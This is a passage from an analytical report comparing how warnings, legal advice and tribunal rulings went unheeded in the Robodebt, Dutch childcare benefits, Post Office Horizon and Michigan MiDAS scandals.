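The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, ordered an investigation in November 2019, and his successor, Alexandra van Huffelen, apologised to Niessen in April 2021. The chair of the parliamentary inquiry said KPMG had confirmed almost all of Niessen's complaints, but KPMG's own summary is more qualified. KPMG supported his account of the standard letters and the missing appeal notices but could not establish how many people they had affected. It also could not verify his claim that the office had wrongly withdrawn 40,000 payment deferrals. A complaints official had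 told Niessen in 2012 that regional offices had restarted collection against about 40,000 people without consulting the benefits department. The official later said there had been no objections left to decide, but admitted that not every letter had received a formal decision.

### A lawyer who saw the same letter many times

Niessen took objections from his unit's shared queue, whereas the lawyer Eva González Pérez saw the files of people who had all used the same childminding agency, Dadim in Eindhoven, which her husband ran. She told the Dutch legal magazine Advocatie that he had shown her a handful of letters in which the tax office stopped parents' childcare benefit without giving reasons. A forgotten document might have explained one letter, but several at once suggested, correctly, that the office had acted against the agency's clients as a group.

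González Pérez spoke to benefits officials in June 2016 and twice in the spring of 2017. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the benefits department, also wrote a critical memo about the case. In June 2019 González Pérez sent transcripts of her conversations to Snel's office, according to papers published by the Tweede Kamer. The following month she complained to the state's lawyers that the head of the tax office had not answered an email about correcting figures, and asked them again to give the Ombudsman the right numbers (Gonzalez Perez (2019)).

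She wrote a letter in December 2017 that the government gave to parliament only five years later, and the June 2019 email became public only in 2023. In a list of questions, members of parliament then asked why nobody could say whether the tax office had sent her a reply that an official had signed (Tweede Kamer, 2023). She made progress mainly by going outside the tax office, to the Ombudsman, members of parliament and journalists.

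Some of her accusations held up less well than others. She filed complaints against two members of CAF, the team that investigated facilitators. According to Advocatie, a draft report by an independent committee concluded that they had shared information from an audit of Dadim but had not been involved in stopping its clients' benefits. She withdrew the complaint in 2022. The draft may clear the two officials of that decision, but it does not make the group action against the families lawful.

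### Michigan: warnings from outside the agency

In Michigan, the best-known warnings came from people who represented claimants. In 2015, Steve Gray, the law professor who criticised the uninformative notices, and other lawyers warned the US Department of Labor about the automatic fraud findings.

It is harder to tell what UIA employees said to their managers. Taylor's email and the replies to Niessen became public because official inquiries obtained documents and questioned witnesses. Michigan held no public inquiry on that scale, so the lack of an equally well-known dissenter there doesn't show that staff were content.

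### Why the warnings did not add up

Niessen received far more attention than Taylor, including a meeting with the head of the tax office, but the attention made little difference. The people who heard him could sympathise, refer him elsewhere or suggest improvements, but none of them took responsibility for finding out how many objections the office had mishandled. KPMG found that each official had dealt with only part of the process, and that nobody could see the whole process or felt responsible for it.

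The way staff recorded cases also hid the problem. The tax office's system listed an objection as completed when staff had answered it with an information letter, so a manager who looked only at the totals would have seen a shrinking backlog. This probably also helps explain why, years later, KPMG could not count the affected cases.

Fear made each warning look more isolated than it was. LINDA., summarising a report in the newspaper NRC, says that Dutch tax officials who wanted to report wrongdoing heard that they were putting their careers at risk. When most people who agree with a complaint keep quiet, a manager hears only from the most persistent one and can more easily blame the complaint on that person's personality.

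Renske Leijten, a member of the committee that wrote *Ongekend onrecht*, argued in the Nationaal Archief's *Ketelaarlezing 2021* (2021) that good archives are crucial to government openness. Good archives would have helped KPMG, which had to rely on interviews where written records no longer existed. But archives help mainly after the event. To catch the problem in 2012, the tax office would have needed someone to register Niessen's complaint and check it against a sample of files.

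### Protection for whistleblowers

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people from retaliation, such as dismissal. This protection might have encouraged Niessen's younger colleagues to speak up. It would have done less for Niessen, who kept his job until he retired, or for Taylor, who had already told the head of her department, because they needed someone with a duty to investigate.

The Dutch government already had rules for reporting suspected wrongdoing, including breaches of the law. Niessen called his complaint a "report of irregularity" in August 2014, but KPMG found no sign that anyone had considered before 2020 whether to register it formally. The compliance officer said that registration depended on the employee's wishes, while other officials found it hard to tell an informal concern from a formal report. Under a Dutch law in force since 2023, an employer who treats someone badly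 after a report must now show that the report was not the reason.

In Australia, independent members of parliament, including Andrew Wilkie, proposed a separate Whistleblower Protection Authority in a bill in February 2025. The Point reported that the Australia Institute, a think tank, was still calling for one in March 2026, after the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its Robodebt findings. According to the same article, public servants had admitted to seeing at least 554 instances of corruption without reporting them. Those cases involved matters such as nepotism and fraud, so they do not show how many officials would stay silent about an unlawful debt programme. An authority could help someone like Taylor if it could demand files and test a sample itself, but if it could only pass her complaint back to DHS, the same managers could end up handling it.

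Subpostmasters could not easily rely on British whistleblower law because it protects workers and they were self-employed. In September 2025 the government introduced the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which proposed a legal duty for public authorities and officials to be candid with inquiries and investigations. That duty would help most once an investigation had begun, but Bates had spent years trying to get one started.

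## Legal advice that was withheld, left in draft or ignored

A manager could treat Taylor's email or Niessen's phone calls as one employee's opinion. Legal advice was harder to dismiss, because an authority can't demand money without a legal basis. In Australia, Britain and the Netherlands, lawyers working for the authorities identified serious legal problems years before the authorities admitted them, but most of the people who needed the advice never saw it.

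### Robodebt: one sentence of advice in 2014

DHS began by misreading the law. In June 2014 its compliance branch wrote that legislation was "not a barrier" to averaging, and cited a section of the Social Security Act that allowed a form of averaging only in specific circumstances. The two officials behind the idea, Scott Britton and Jayson Ryman, were not lawyers. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the Royal Commission's findings, there is no evidence that they knew then that averaging, as Robodebt later used it, was unlawful.

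That October, DHS described the idea to DSS, whose staff knew the legislation better. One DSS officer told the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) that she had found it laughable, and another said it had made him want to swear, but neither told DHS. On 7 November David Mason, a DSS policy official, wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation", which required officials to assess earnings fortnight by fortnight. He could not see how DHS would defend such a debt in a tribunal, particularly when it had the power to ask employers for the real figures.

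DSS then asked its own lawyers for a formal opinion. On 18 December they replied in a single sentence that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". This was much less clear than Mason's email. "May not" was cautious legal wording, and an official who wanted the programme to go ahead could read it as leaving the question open. According to SBS, Cameron Brown, a DSS official, told the Royal Commission that he had seen no need for a further opinion from the government's own solicitor because the internal advice should have ended the proposal. DSS did not pass the advice on before Christmas.

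### 2015: a Cabinet submission without the advice

DHS had lawyers too, but asked them narrower questions. On 8 January 2015 Ryman asked whether the department could automatically apply the result of a review if a person did not respond. The lawyers answered that and two other questions six days later. They did not consider whether averaging was lawful, because Ryman had not asked. SBS reports that DHS sought legal advice three times that year without asking this question.

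On 20 January, DSS eventually sent DHS comments setting out its legal objection. Mark Withnell passed them to two DHS managers with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He, Britton and Ryman drafted a reply that they later accepted had not dealt with the legal point. Withnell then removed every mention of averaging, and of the need for new legislation, from the draft brief for Scott Morrison. The final version told Morrison that the law would have to change, but a reader could easily miss that averaging was the reason. Morrison signed it on 20 February.

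DHS promised in the March submission to Cabinet that the way income was assessed would not change, which also dealt with DSS's objection. If DHS no longer planned to average people's income, the 2014 advice concerned an abandoned idea, and DSS had no reason to repeat it to ministers.

The Royal Commission concluded that the submission was likely to mislead ministers who did not know its history. It thought Marise Payne was entitled to rely on the assurance that nothing would change. It was more critical of Morrison. Less than five weeks earlier, he had signed a brief that said the law had to change, but he did not ask why this was no longer necessary.

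### 2017: an argument that DHS's own lawyers thought weak

When the complaints became national news in January 2017, DHS still had no advice on whether averaging was lawful. Its acting head requested it on 6 January. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell told staff to stop working on his request because she was concerned that the Ombudsman might discover the programme was unlawful.

DHS lawyers had meanwhile been looking for an argument in favour of averaging. Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer at the department, told the Royal Commission that he had raised concerns that year and considered the argument weak. Catherine Holmes, the commissioner, called it "about as lame as you can get", according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

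Annette Musolino, the department's chief counsel, did not tell its executives in writing that their position was weak or that they should get an outside opinion. In Public Spectrum's *Robodebt scheme not reviewed due to 'stretched resources'*, she explains that officials discussed outside advice but decided against it because they were already struggling to deal with the Ombudsman, parliamentary inquiries and the media. Those pressures could explain a delay of some weeks, but an outside barrister would have done most of the work, and the advice would have helped officials deal with all three.

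In July the barrister Peter Hanks criticised the legal basis of Robodebt at a conference. A colleague emailed Musolino a summary while Hanks was still speaking, and she sent one to Campbell the same evening. DHS did not seek independent advice after this either.

DSS asked its lawyers again. Anne Pulford, who had checked the 2014 advice, now wrote that DHS could use averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that her advice was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced her. Running out of other options does not make an annual total better evidence of what a person earned each fortnight. DSS now had two conflicting opinions, and Serena Wilson misled the Ombudsman about the earlier one.

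### 2018: why an unfinished draft was useful

Renée Leon, who had replaced Campbell as head of DHS, asked Musolino in about April 2018 whether the programme was lawful and, by Leon's account, asked more than once. Musolino said it was, because an official could rely on the best evidence available at the time. The Royal Commission objected that the best available evidence must still be good enough to support the decision.

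At DSS, Kristin Lumley, an assistant director, had doubted the legality of averaging since early 2017 but could not get approval to seek outside advice until July 2018, when another manager, Allyson Essex, agreed. The law firm Clayton Utz sent its draft on 14 August, and The Canberra Times reports that it labelled the scheme illegal. InDaily Queensland's *If legal advice isn't what the government wants to hear* (2022) reports that the firm offered to "rework" the advice "subtly", though it saw little room to do so. DSS paid the bill and took no steps to have the draft finalised. Essex said she had discussed it with a more senior official, Nathan Williamson. He denied this and said he had first learned of it in November 2019.

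Pulford told the Royal Commission that DSS normally received outside advice in draft and then decided what to do with it. This practice is reasonable because outside lawyers can misunderstand how a programme works, and the department can correct them before they sign. But in this case the firm had already indicated that its conclusion would hardly change.

A signed opinion would have forced DSS either to tell DHS and the ministers that the debts were unlawful or to let the programme continue with a final opinion in its files saying so. While the advice remained a draft, an official could truthfully say that DSS had no final advice, and nobody had to take responsibility for rejecting the draft. The lawyers could wait for instructions from the policy staff, who could regard the draft as a matter for the lawyers.

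The Royal Commission recommended that DSS and DHS's successor either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had decided not to. Under that rule, officials would have had to do one or the other with the Clayton Utz draft by 14 November 2018, a year before the government stopped relying on averaging alone. The Commission also recommended that Cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. These rules would make it harder to suppress unwelcome advice, but would do less about officials who, like Ryman, never ask for it.

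About 81 per cent of the reviews, those from 2017 onward, came after DHS's lawyers had failed to find a convincing argument for averaging. The Australian Government, in its response to the Royal Commission, counted 220,439 reviews before 2017, 681,292 under the version of the scheme introduced early that year, and 247,459 under a later version. The later version began in October 2018, after DSS had received the Clayton Utz draft. Not every review produced an averaged debt.

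DHS put the question to the Solicitor-General, the government's most authoritative legal adviser, in August 2019. He answered about a month later, in September, that the government had no proper legal basis for debts that rested solely on averaging. Getting this answer had taken almost five years, nearly all of it before DHS asked. DHS then took six weeks to show the opinion to DSS, according to Lawyers Weekly. The Royal Commission thought that if DSS had shared the Clayton Utz draft a year earlier, DHS should have gone to the Solicitor-General sooner.

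In *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (2024), Richard Mulgan places major responsibility on the heads of the in-house legal divisions, who did not pass on their staff's doubts, and on senior leaders, who did not press for an independent opinion. The evidence supports him. Mason, Gladman and Lumley had all seen the problem, but none of them had the authority to stop the programme or take the question outside the department on their own.

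### The Royal Commission and the NACC

The Royal Commission referred six people to the NACC in a sealed chapter. The NACC published its report in March 2026, including the sealed findings.

| Person | Royal Commission's sealed findings | NACC's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, DHS | Knew the Cabinet submission hid averaging and the legal problem, and helped to write it | Serious corrupt conduct: misled DSS officers |
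| Serena Wilson, DSS | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, DSS | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, DHS | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated DHS's case in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, DHS | Knowingly involved in misleading a Cabinet committee; stopped work on legal advice and a consultants' report | No corrupt conduct |
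| Scott Morrison, minister | Had been warned about averaging and did not make sure Cabinet knew | No corrupt conduct |

The two bodies applied different tests. The Royal Commission investigated what had gone wrong and who was responsible, and it could refer a person if the evidence might raise a corruption issue. The NACC had to decide whether the conduct was corrupt, which in these cases meant dishonesty or a breach of public trust. It used the balance of probabilities but followed court decisions that call for stronger proof of more serious allegations. An official who gave poor advice or failed to ask an obvious question could therefore deserve the Royal Commission's criticism without being corrupt.

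This partly explains why the NACC and the Royal Commission differed over Musolino. The allegation against her was dishonesty, so the NACC could clear her even if her advice to Leon was wrong. But the Royal Commission had also found that she cited a legal principle she knew did not exist, which is hard to reconcile with the NACC's finding.

The two commissions also disagreed about whether Withnell had meant to mislead Cabinet. The Royal Commission thought he had. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he had deliberately misled two DSS officers, Murray Kimber and Paul McBride, by telling them that the new system would not involve averaging. It was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead Cabinet, because Britton and Ryman might have persuaded him by 26 February 2015 that no new law was necessary. That is possible, since DHS had used averaging in a limited way for decades, but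 he had still hidden the plan to use it from the officials best able to tell him he was wrong.

The Royal Commission had evidence that Ryman removed averaging from the submission on instructions from either Withnell or Britton. Withnell told the NACC that he himself had drafted the changes that made it look as if averaging would not be used, and that he had always known DHS would use it. Prosecutors can't use this evidence against him. Without it, the NACC thought there would be reasonable doubt about what he had done and known, so it did not refer him for prosecution. It reached the same conclusion about Wilson.

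According to AAP, Morrison said the NACC had rightly concluded that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice. That is reasonable, because a minister can't personally check the law behind every budget proposal. But Morrison had been advised in February that the law had to change, and he didn't need legal expertise to notice that this advice had disappeared by March.

In April 2024 the NACC decided not to investigate any of the six. After complaints, its inspector found that the head of the NACC had engaged in "officer misconduct" by mismanaging a conflict of interest involving one of them. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals and decided in February 2025 that the NACC should investigate. AAP's headline on the reaction to the NACC's final report quoted the words "grossly disappointing" and described a victim's despair.

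The NACC made no recommendations because it thought the reforms that followed the Royal Commission should be enough. It held all 35 days of hearings in private, so it is hard for outsiders to tell why it accepted accounts that the Royal Commission had rejected after public questioning. The lack of prosecutions is easier to defend because it resulted largely from the rules of evidence.

### Horizon: the Clarke advice

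Simon Clarke was a barrister at Cartwright King, a law firm that prosecuted subpostmasters for the Post Office. For years the prosecution had relied on Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, to assure courts that Horizon worked, and he had done so at Seema Misra's trial. In the summer of 2013 Clarke learned that Jenkins had told the forensic accountants Second Sight about two bugs. The BBC's *Post Office 'misled and deceived me' says key lawyer* describes a phone call transcript confirming that Jenkins knew of both and could not be sure there were no others.

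An expert witness owes a duty to the court rather than to the side that calls him, and must reveal facts that weaken his opinion. In *Advice on the Use of the Expert Evidence*, dated 15 July, Clarke (2013) wrote that Jenkins had not disclosed what he knew, "in plain breach of his duty as an expert witness". Jenkins later told the public inquiry that he had not understood these duties, and if that is true, the lawyers who instructed him share the blame.

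Clarke also explained that a prosecutor must keep checking throughout a case whether it has information that the defence should see. It must disclose that information or drop the case, unless a judge agrees that the public interest requires secrecy. After a conviction, it must still disclose anything that casts doubt on the verdict. The Post Office therefore had to consider past trials as well as future ones.

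Clarke had already advised the Post Office on 3 July to keep one central record of Horizon's defects, complaints and Fujitsu's fixes. Without one, a lawyer could search the files, find nothing and honestly tell a defendant that there was nothing to disclose. Within weeks, Clarke heard that someone had told staff to shred the minutes of a meeting about Horizon bugs. In The Independent's *Post Office staff defended Horizon in ‘an almost religious panic’, inquiry told* (2024), he calls the instruction, allegedly from the Post Office's head of security, John Scott, a "deliberate back-covering exercise". On 2 August he wrote a second advice, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry as *Disclosure The Duty to Record and Retain Material* (2025). He warned that a prosecutor must record and keep relevant material and can't avoid the duty to disclose it by not writing it down.

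The Post Office acted on part of this advice. It stopped relying on Jenkins in court, and its own prosecutions ended that autumn. Barristers at Cartwright King, later joined by others from outside the firm, reviewed old cases. One of Clarke's colleagues told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that when a convicted person was entitled to disclosure, they advised the Post Office to send Second Sight's interim report and a report by Helen Rose, the analyst who had investigated the automatic reversal at Lepton.

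A subpostmaster who received both could learn that Horizon had faults, but not that the Post Office's own barrister considered its expert witness, Jenkins, unreliable. For someone convicted with Jenkins's help, that was probably the most important fact. The review also had an obvious weakness, because it began with lawyers from a firm that had brought some of the prosecutions.

The Post Office could have written to everyone convicted with Jenkins's evidence to say that he had known about bugs and had not told the court. It had some reason to keep Clarke's words private, since legal advice is normally confidential. But that confidentiality did not cover the facts, so it could have sent the letters without releasing any of the advice.

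The appellants' lawyers did not see the advice until late 2020, while preparing the appeals of Jo Hamilton and others. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Disclosure note in relation to the context for ‘The Clarke Advice’*, the Post Office had planned to release it that December. By then, more than seven years after the advice was written, some of the people it might have helped had died.

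### The Netherlands: the Palmen memo

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a senior lawyer in the tax office's benefits department, wrote a memo about the families who had used the Dadim childminding agency in Eindhoven. The Council of State had just ruled against the tax office in one parent's case. Palmen concluded that the office had acted wrongly towards the families and recommended that it compensate them.

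Like the DSS lawyers in 2014, she doubted whether the practice was lawful, but she also proposed what to do for people it had already harmed. That made her advice expensive to accept, because the office had stopped payments to other groups in much the same way. If it had compensated the Eindhoven families, it would have had to explain why the others should get nothing.

Palmen's superiors did not follow her recommendation to compensate the parents. The office kept defending itself against them, and the first compensation reached the Eindhoven families only around the end of 2019. Parliament did not receive the memo until October 2020, more than three and a half years after Palmen wrote it. Menno Snel, who had by then resigned as junior finance minister, said he had not known about it. During those years members of parliament repeatedly questioned the government about the affair without knowing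 that one of its own lawyers had recommended compensation.

Palmen told the parliamentary committee about her memo in November 2020. In December 2024 she joined the cabinet as state secretary for benefits and redress, in charge of compensating the victims.

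## Tribunals and courts

Mason, Clarke and Palmen could only advise the people they worked for. A tribunal member or judge can cancel a debt or acquit a defendant without the authority's agreement. In all four countries, adjudicators heard disputed cases for years before the programmes ended. Some got the law right but could decide only the case in front of them. Others ruled for the authority in cases that could have changed the outcome for thousands of people.

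### Australia: 431 decisions that hardly anyone could read

A person who disputed a Robodebt could ask DHS for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT). The AAT carried out *merits review*, in which a tribunal member looks again at the facts and law of one person's case and makes a new decision. It had no power to stop the programme that produced the debt.

The tribunal had two tiers, which worked very differently:

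| | First tier | Second tier |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Private, with only the recipient present | Both sides had to appear |
| Decision | Unpublished | Usually published |
| Next step for either side | A fresh hearing in the second tier | An appeal to the Federal Court on a question of law |

*Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) gives the Royal Commission's count of first-tier tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022. In 431 decisions, the tribunal questioned whether averaging could prove a person's income or debt. In about 114, it accepted averaging in the circumstances. The tribunal therefore questioned averaging in about 79 per cent of the decisions that addressed the point.

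Counting the 114 decisions overstates their support for DHS. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found that they did not address the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful. In some of the 431 decisions, members held that averaged debts were unlawful, but in many others they found only that the averaged figure was too weak as evidence in that case, which did not settle whether averaging was lawful.

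Terry Carney, a law professor who had worked at the tribunal for almost 40 years, ruled on 8 March 2017 that averaging annual income over fortnights could not prove an overpayment and so could not create a debt. He also found that recipients did not have to produce payslips to avoid a debt. Before deciding, he had used a legal power to make DHS answer specific questions of law, and had invited it to the hearing. DHS did not attend. In its written submissions, it left two of his questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled against averaging four more times that year.

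### Why DHS obeyed the rulings but did not appeal

One of those later rulings, on 7 September 2017, concerned a man from whom DHS had demanded A$9,342 two years earlier. DHS followed Carney's directions, recalculated the debt as A$551.19 and refunded A$5,730.81. The man then claimed compensation and said he would talk to a television programme, so the case reached Renée Leon, the new head of DHS, who asked in writing whether the department had made an error.

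Annette Musolino, the chief counsel, replied in March 2018 that DHS had made no error, because it had used the information it had and the man had not supplied his actual earnings. Her email appears in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report. DHS had given up 94 per cent of the debt while still defending the way it had calculated the debt.

Carney told the Royal Commission that the department normally appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy, according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023). But it never appealed a ruling against a Robodebt. DHS lawyers reviewed the first-tier decisions and concluded that they contained no error of law and so gave no grounds for a challenge.

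This explanation works for a decision in which a member found the evidence too weak, but not for Carney's March ruling, because if that ruling contained no legal error, averaging was unlawful. DHS also did not need a legal error to go to the second tier, where a member would have decided the whole case again.

A May 2018 recommendation gives a more convincing reason. It advised against a challenge because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach. An appeal would probably have produced a published decision, and a further appeal could have led to a Federal Court judgment that applied to every averaged debt.

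By a rough calculation, obeying the decisions instead cost DHS little. If each of the 431 decisions cancelled a debt of A$2,546, the mean in the 2015 pilot, the total would be about A$1.1 million, less than 0.1 per cent of the A$1.2 billion that DHS had originally hoped to save. If an appeal carried even a 1 per cent risk of ending the programme, the expected loss would be A$12 million. But a department confident of winning would still have had good reason to appeal, since a published victory would have discouraged other challenges.

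DHS may not have weighed the risk so deliberately every time. LSJ reports that the department had no systematic way to review tribunal decisions. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling that the debts were unenforceable. If officials treated each loss as a routine correction, the rulings could have accumulated without anyone planning it. The May 2018 recommendation shows only that someone understood the danger by then.

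Recipients who won had nothing left to appeal against, so only DHS could take a ruling against averaging to a higher level. Rules requiring the government to litigate fairly also obliged DHS to tell the tribunal about Carney's March decision in later cases, but it did not. Later recipients therefore had no way of knowing about the decision, and later tribunal members might not have known either. Meanwhile, DHS justified its use of averaging by pointing out that not every member rejected it, a disagreement that an appeal would have resolved.

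The Federal Court made a similar criticism in 2021, saying the government could have avoided the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions or appealing against them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the passage.

The government did not renew Carney's appointment in September 2017. Crikey reports that his colleague Andrea Treble, who had also found flaws in Centrelink's calculations that March, had left by then too, and presents the departures as punishment. The Royal Commission did not find enough evidence that anyone had removed members to prevent scrutiny. Carney said he was pleased in retrospect, because he could criticise the programme publicly sooner. His 2018 journal article helped lead DSS to seek the Clayton Utz advice, so he may have influenced the department more after he left the tribunal.

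### The Netherlands: a court that could have changed the rule

Dutch parents whose objection failed could go to a district court, and either side could then appeal to the Council of State. Its rulings, unlike those of the AAT's first tier, effectively settled the law for everyone. From 2011 until October 2019, it upheld all-or-nothing recovery, according to Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire*.

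The Council accepted the tax office's view that parents who had not met every condition were entitled to nothing. It also held that once the office had reduced a benefit to zero, the office had to reclaim the full amount and could not take the family's circumstances into account.

Some district judges tried to avoid this result by giving parents credit for what they had paid, but the tax office could appeal and the Council overturned such rulings. Other judges then had little reason to try, because a ruling in the parents' favour would probably only delay the demand and put them through more litigation. In October 2021 a working group of district judges published its own review, concluding that the courts had not given parents the protection they needed.

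The Council changed course in October 2019. The tax office now had to award parents a corresponding part of the benefit if they could show that they had paid part of the cost. Aarrass, Eleveld and colleagues explain in *De ontwikkeling van het evenredigheidsbeginsel in Nederland sinds de toeslagenaffaire* that the office had to apply the principle of proportionality both when it set the benefit and when it reclaimed it. Nextens reported that the change affected hundreds of cases still before the courts. The change did not automatically reopen closed cases.

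Judges and lawyers disagreed about whether the Council could have done this earlier. *Ongekend onrecht* said the law did not require such harsh treatment and that judges had reasoned away the principles of good administration that should have protected people. Van Ettekoven (2021), the president of the Council's judicial division, replied in "Tussen wet en recht" ("between statute and justice") that it was highly unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge the highest administrative court on a point of law.

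Judicial restraint was reasonable if the law had only one possible meaning. Parliament had chosen strict conditions for the benefit, and a judge who ignores a law because its results are harsh takes over parliament's job. But the constitutional lawyer Besselink argued that the law could be read in more than one way. In 2019 the Council adopted a milder reading without waiting for parliament to rewrite the law, which supports his view.

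The Council then reviewed its own conduct, with guidance from an outside committee led by the rector of Utrecht University. It concluded that it could and should have abandoned the strict line sooner, and it expressed regret (Raad van State, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken*, 2021). A court that reviews itself may be too lenient, but this conclusion is fairly convincing because it went against the Council's interest and its president's initial defence.

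The Council had heard many of these cases and had seen how often small gaps led to large debts, but it knew less about how the tax office had chosen the families. A judge deciding whether one mother had proved she paid her share might not learn that the office had stopped the benefits of 200 other families on the same suspicion.

### England: the presumption that the computer was working

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred English criminal courts from relying on a document produced by a computer unless the prosecution showed that the computer had been operating properly and that nobody had misused it in a way that made the document inaccurate.

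The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal the section. It thought the requirement was becoming impractical as computers grew more complex, and that most computer errors were either obvious or came from the data people entered. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* criticises the Commission's conclusions and notes that the Post Office had supported the change. The repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise.

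Horizon's bugs contradicted the Commission's view of computer errors. When the software recorded a receipt twice, the error was not obvious because it looked like missing cash. People who assume that most errors come from the data entered will also tend to blame whoever entered it, which in a post office was the subpostmaster or an assistant.

The presumption is also a poor guide to disputed cases, even when a system nearly always works. Suppose 11,000 branches each balance their accounts 12 times a year, and that of these 132,000 balances, 132 show a large false shortfall caused by a software fault and another 132 show a large real one caused by theft. Horizon is then right 99.9 per cent of the time, but half of the 264 large shortfalls are false. Investigators and courts see only those 264, so the software's general reliability is little help in judging whether a particular subpostmaster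 is a thief.

Lee Castleton's case was a civil claim, to which section 69 had never applied. Civil courts had dropped a similar rule in the 1990s. The High Court judge, Richard Havery, held that Castleton had to show that the branch accounts were wrong because he had signed them. Castleton had neither a lawyer nor a computer expert. Anne Chambers, the Fujitsu engineer who had examined his records in 2004, gave evidence for the Post Office. In January 2007 Havery concluded that Horizon had been working properly and that the shortfall was real. The burden came mainly from the law on signed accounts, but the result was much the same as under the presumption, because Castleton had to prove a fault in a system he could not inspect.

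Seema Misra, tried in 2010, did have lawyers and an expert, Charles McLachlan. He could describe the kinds of fault that might have caused the loss at her branch in Surrey, but he had too little data to show that one had. Her lawyers asked the court several times to stop the case because the prosecution had not disclosed enough, and the court refused. The jury heard from Gareth Jenkins, the Fujitsu engineer whose evidence Simon Clarke later condemned. The judge reminded the jury that there was no direct evidence that Misra had taken any money, but they convicted her.

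The defence in Misra's trial had challenged Horizon and both sides had called experts, so the presumption did not formally decide the case, but it still hindered the defence in practice. To overcome the assumption that Horizon worked, the defence needed to identify a specific fault, which it could not do without the error records and transaction data that Fujitsu held. The prosecution could treat a request for all of this material as speculation because the defence had not yet found a fault.

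Restoring section 69 would probably not have prevented her conviction. Someone at Fujitsu would have had to confirm that Horizon was working properly, and Jenkins was willing to tell a jury much the same thing. A rule that required the Post Office to hand over Horizon's known error log whenever a defendant disputed a shortfall would have helped her more.

### Reform of the presumption

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which asked for views on changing the rule. The government has to decide which evidence a new rule should cover. A text message on a phone and a shortfall calculated by accounting software are both digital evidence, but the shortfall depends much more on whether the software is correct. If prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, trials for fraud and sexual offences, which often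 involve large amounts of digital material, could take much longer.

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* argues that no change to the presumption of computer reliability would protect people from a party that misleads the court. That is true of Jenkins's evidence. But the ministry acknowledges that defendants might be better able to question computer evidence without the presumption, and both Castleton and Misra needed to be able to do so.

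Computer Weekly reports that BCS, the professional body for information technology, told the ministry that the presumption was increasingly unfit for purpose. Stephen Mason, a former lawyer who had long called for reform, proposed a code of practice for judges and lawyers that people with technical knowledge would update regularly. A code could distinguish between kinds of evidence more easily than a single rule, but it would help a defendant like Misra only if judges used it to order disclosure.

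The consultation closed in April 2025. In September 2026 the ministry's web page still listed it as a "closed call for evidence", which suggests the government had not yet announced a decision. The presumption therefore seems to have remained in force about 13 years after the Post Office's Horizon prosecutions ended.

### Michigan: judges who overturned most of the findings they saw

A claimant in Michigan who disputed a finding of fraud could ask the UIA to reconsider it and then appeal to an administrative law judge. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, only 8 per cent of appeals ended with the finding upheld.

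This is what one would expect if the judges asked for evidence of a knowing falsehood, since averaged wages did not provide any.

Open Minds is mistaken to treat the 8 per cent as proof that MiDAS was wrong 92 per cent of the time, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. But the appeals were a very good guide to the overall error rate, since the UIA's own review in 2016 upheld only about 6.5 per cent of the automatic findings. The UIA's managers could have learned how bad the findings were from the judges' decisions alone.

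Few of the people wrongly accused seem to have reached a judge. In April 2016 the auditor found that the UIA had not given proper notice to people accused in 2014, which had prevented them from appealing in time. The UIA later had to reverse many findings itself, which suggests that appeals had left most of the errors uncorrected.

Winning did not always end a case. The agency pursued Jason Doss, a car worker, over benefits he had already successfully defended before a judge.

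### One case at a time

English judges had little chance of noticing a pattern. The Post Office prosecuted about one subpostmaster a week, while England and Wales have more than 70 Crown Court centres. An even spread would have given each centre fewer than one case a year, perhaps before a different judge each time. Many defendants pleaded guilty, as Jo Hamilton did, so the court heard no challenge to Horizon. The failures became much easier to see when the Court of Appeal considered 42 convictions together in 2021.

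Australia's Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on how well administrative law was working, could have examined the tribunal's decisions as a whole. Its members included the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. The government stopped funding it in the 2015–16 Budget, which also introduced Robodebt. Kyrou thinks the Council would probably have called publicly for the programme to end. That may be too optimistic, because the Council may have been inactive even before it lost its funding. Gillian Triggs, a former member, told Crikey that when she asked why she had heard nothing about meetings, an official said the Council had not met for a long time.

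The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the AAT in October 2024, under a law that also revived the Council. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and it can order a department to attend a hearing. Its president can send an important case to a senior panel, and other members must normally consider the panel's guidance in similar cases. The president must also tell ministers about systemic problems. Kyrou, who was president of the AAT when he described these changes, thinks the tribunal would have started to address Robodebt by March 2017 under the new law.

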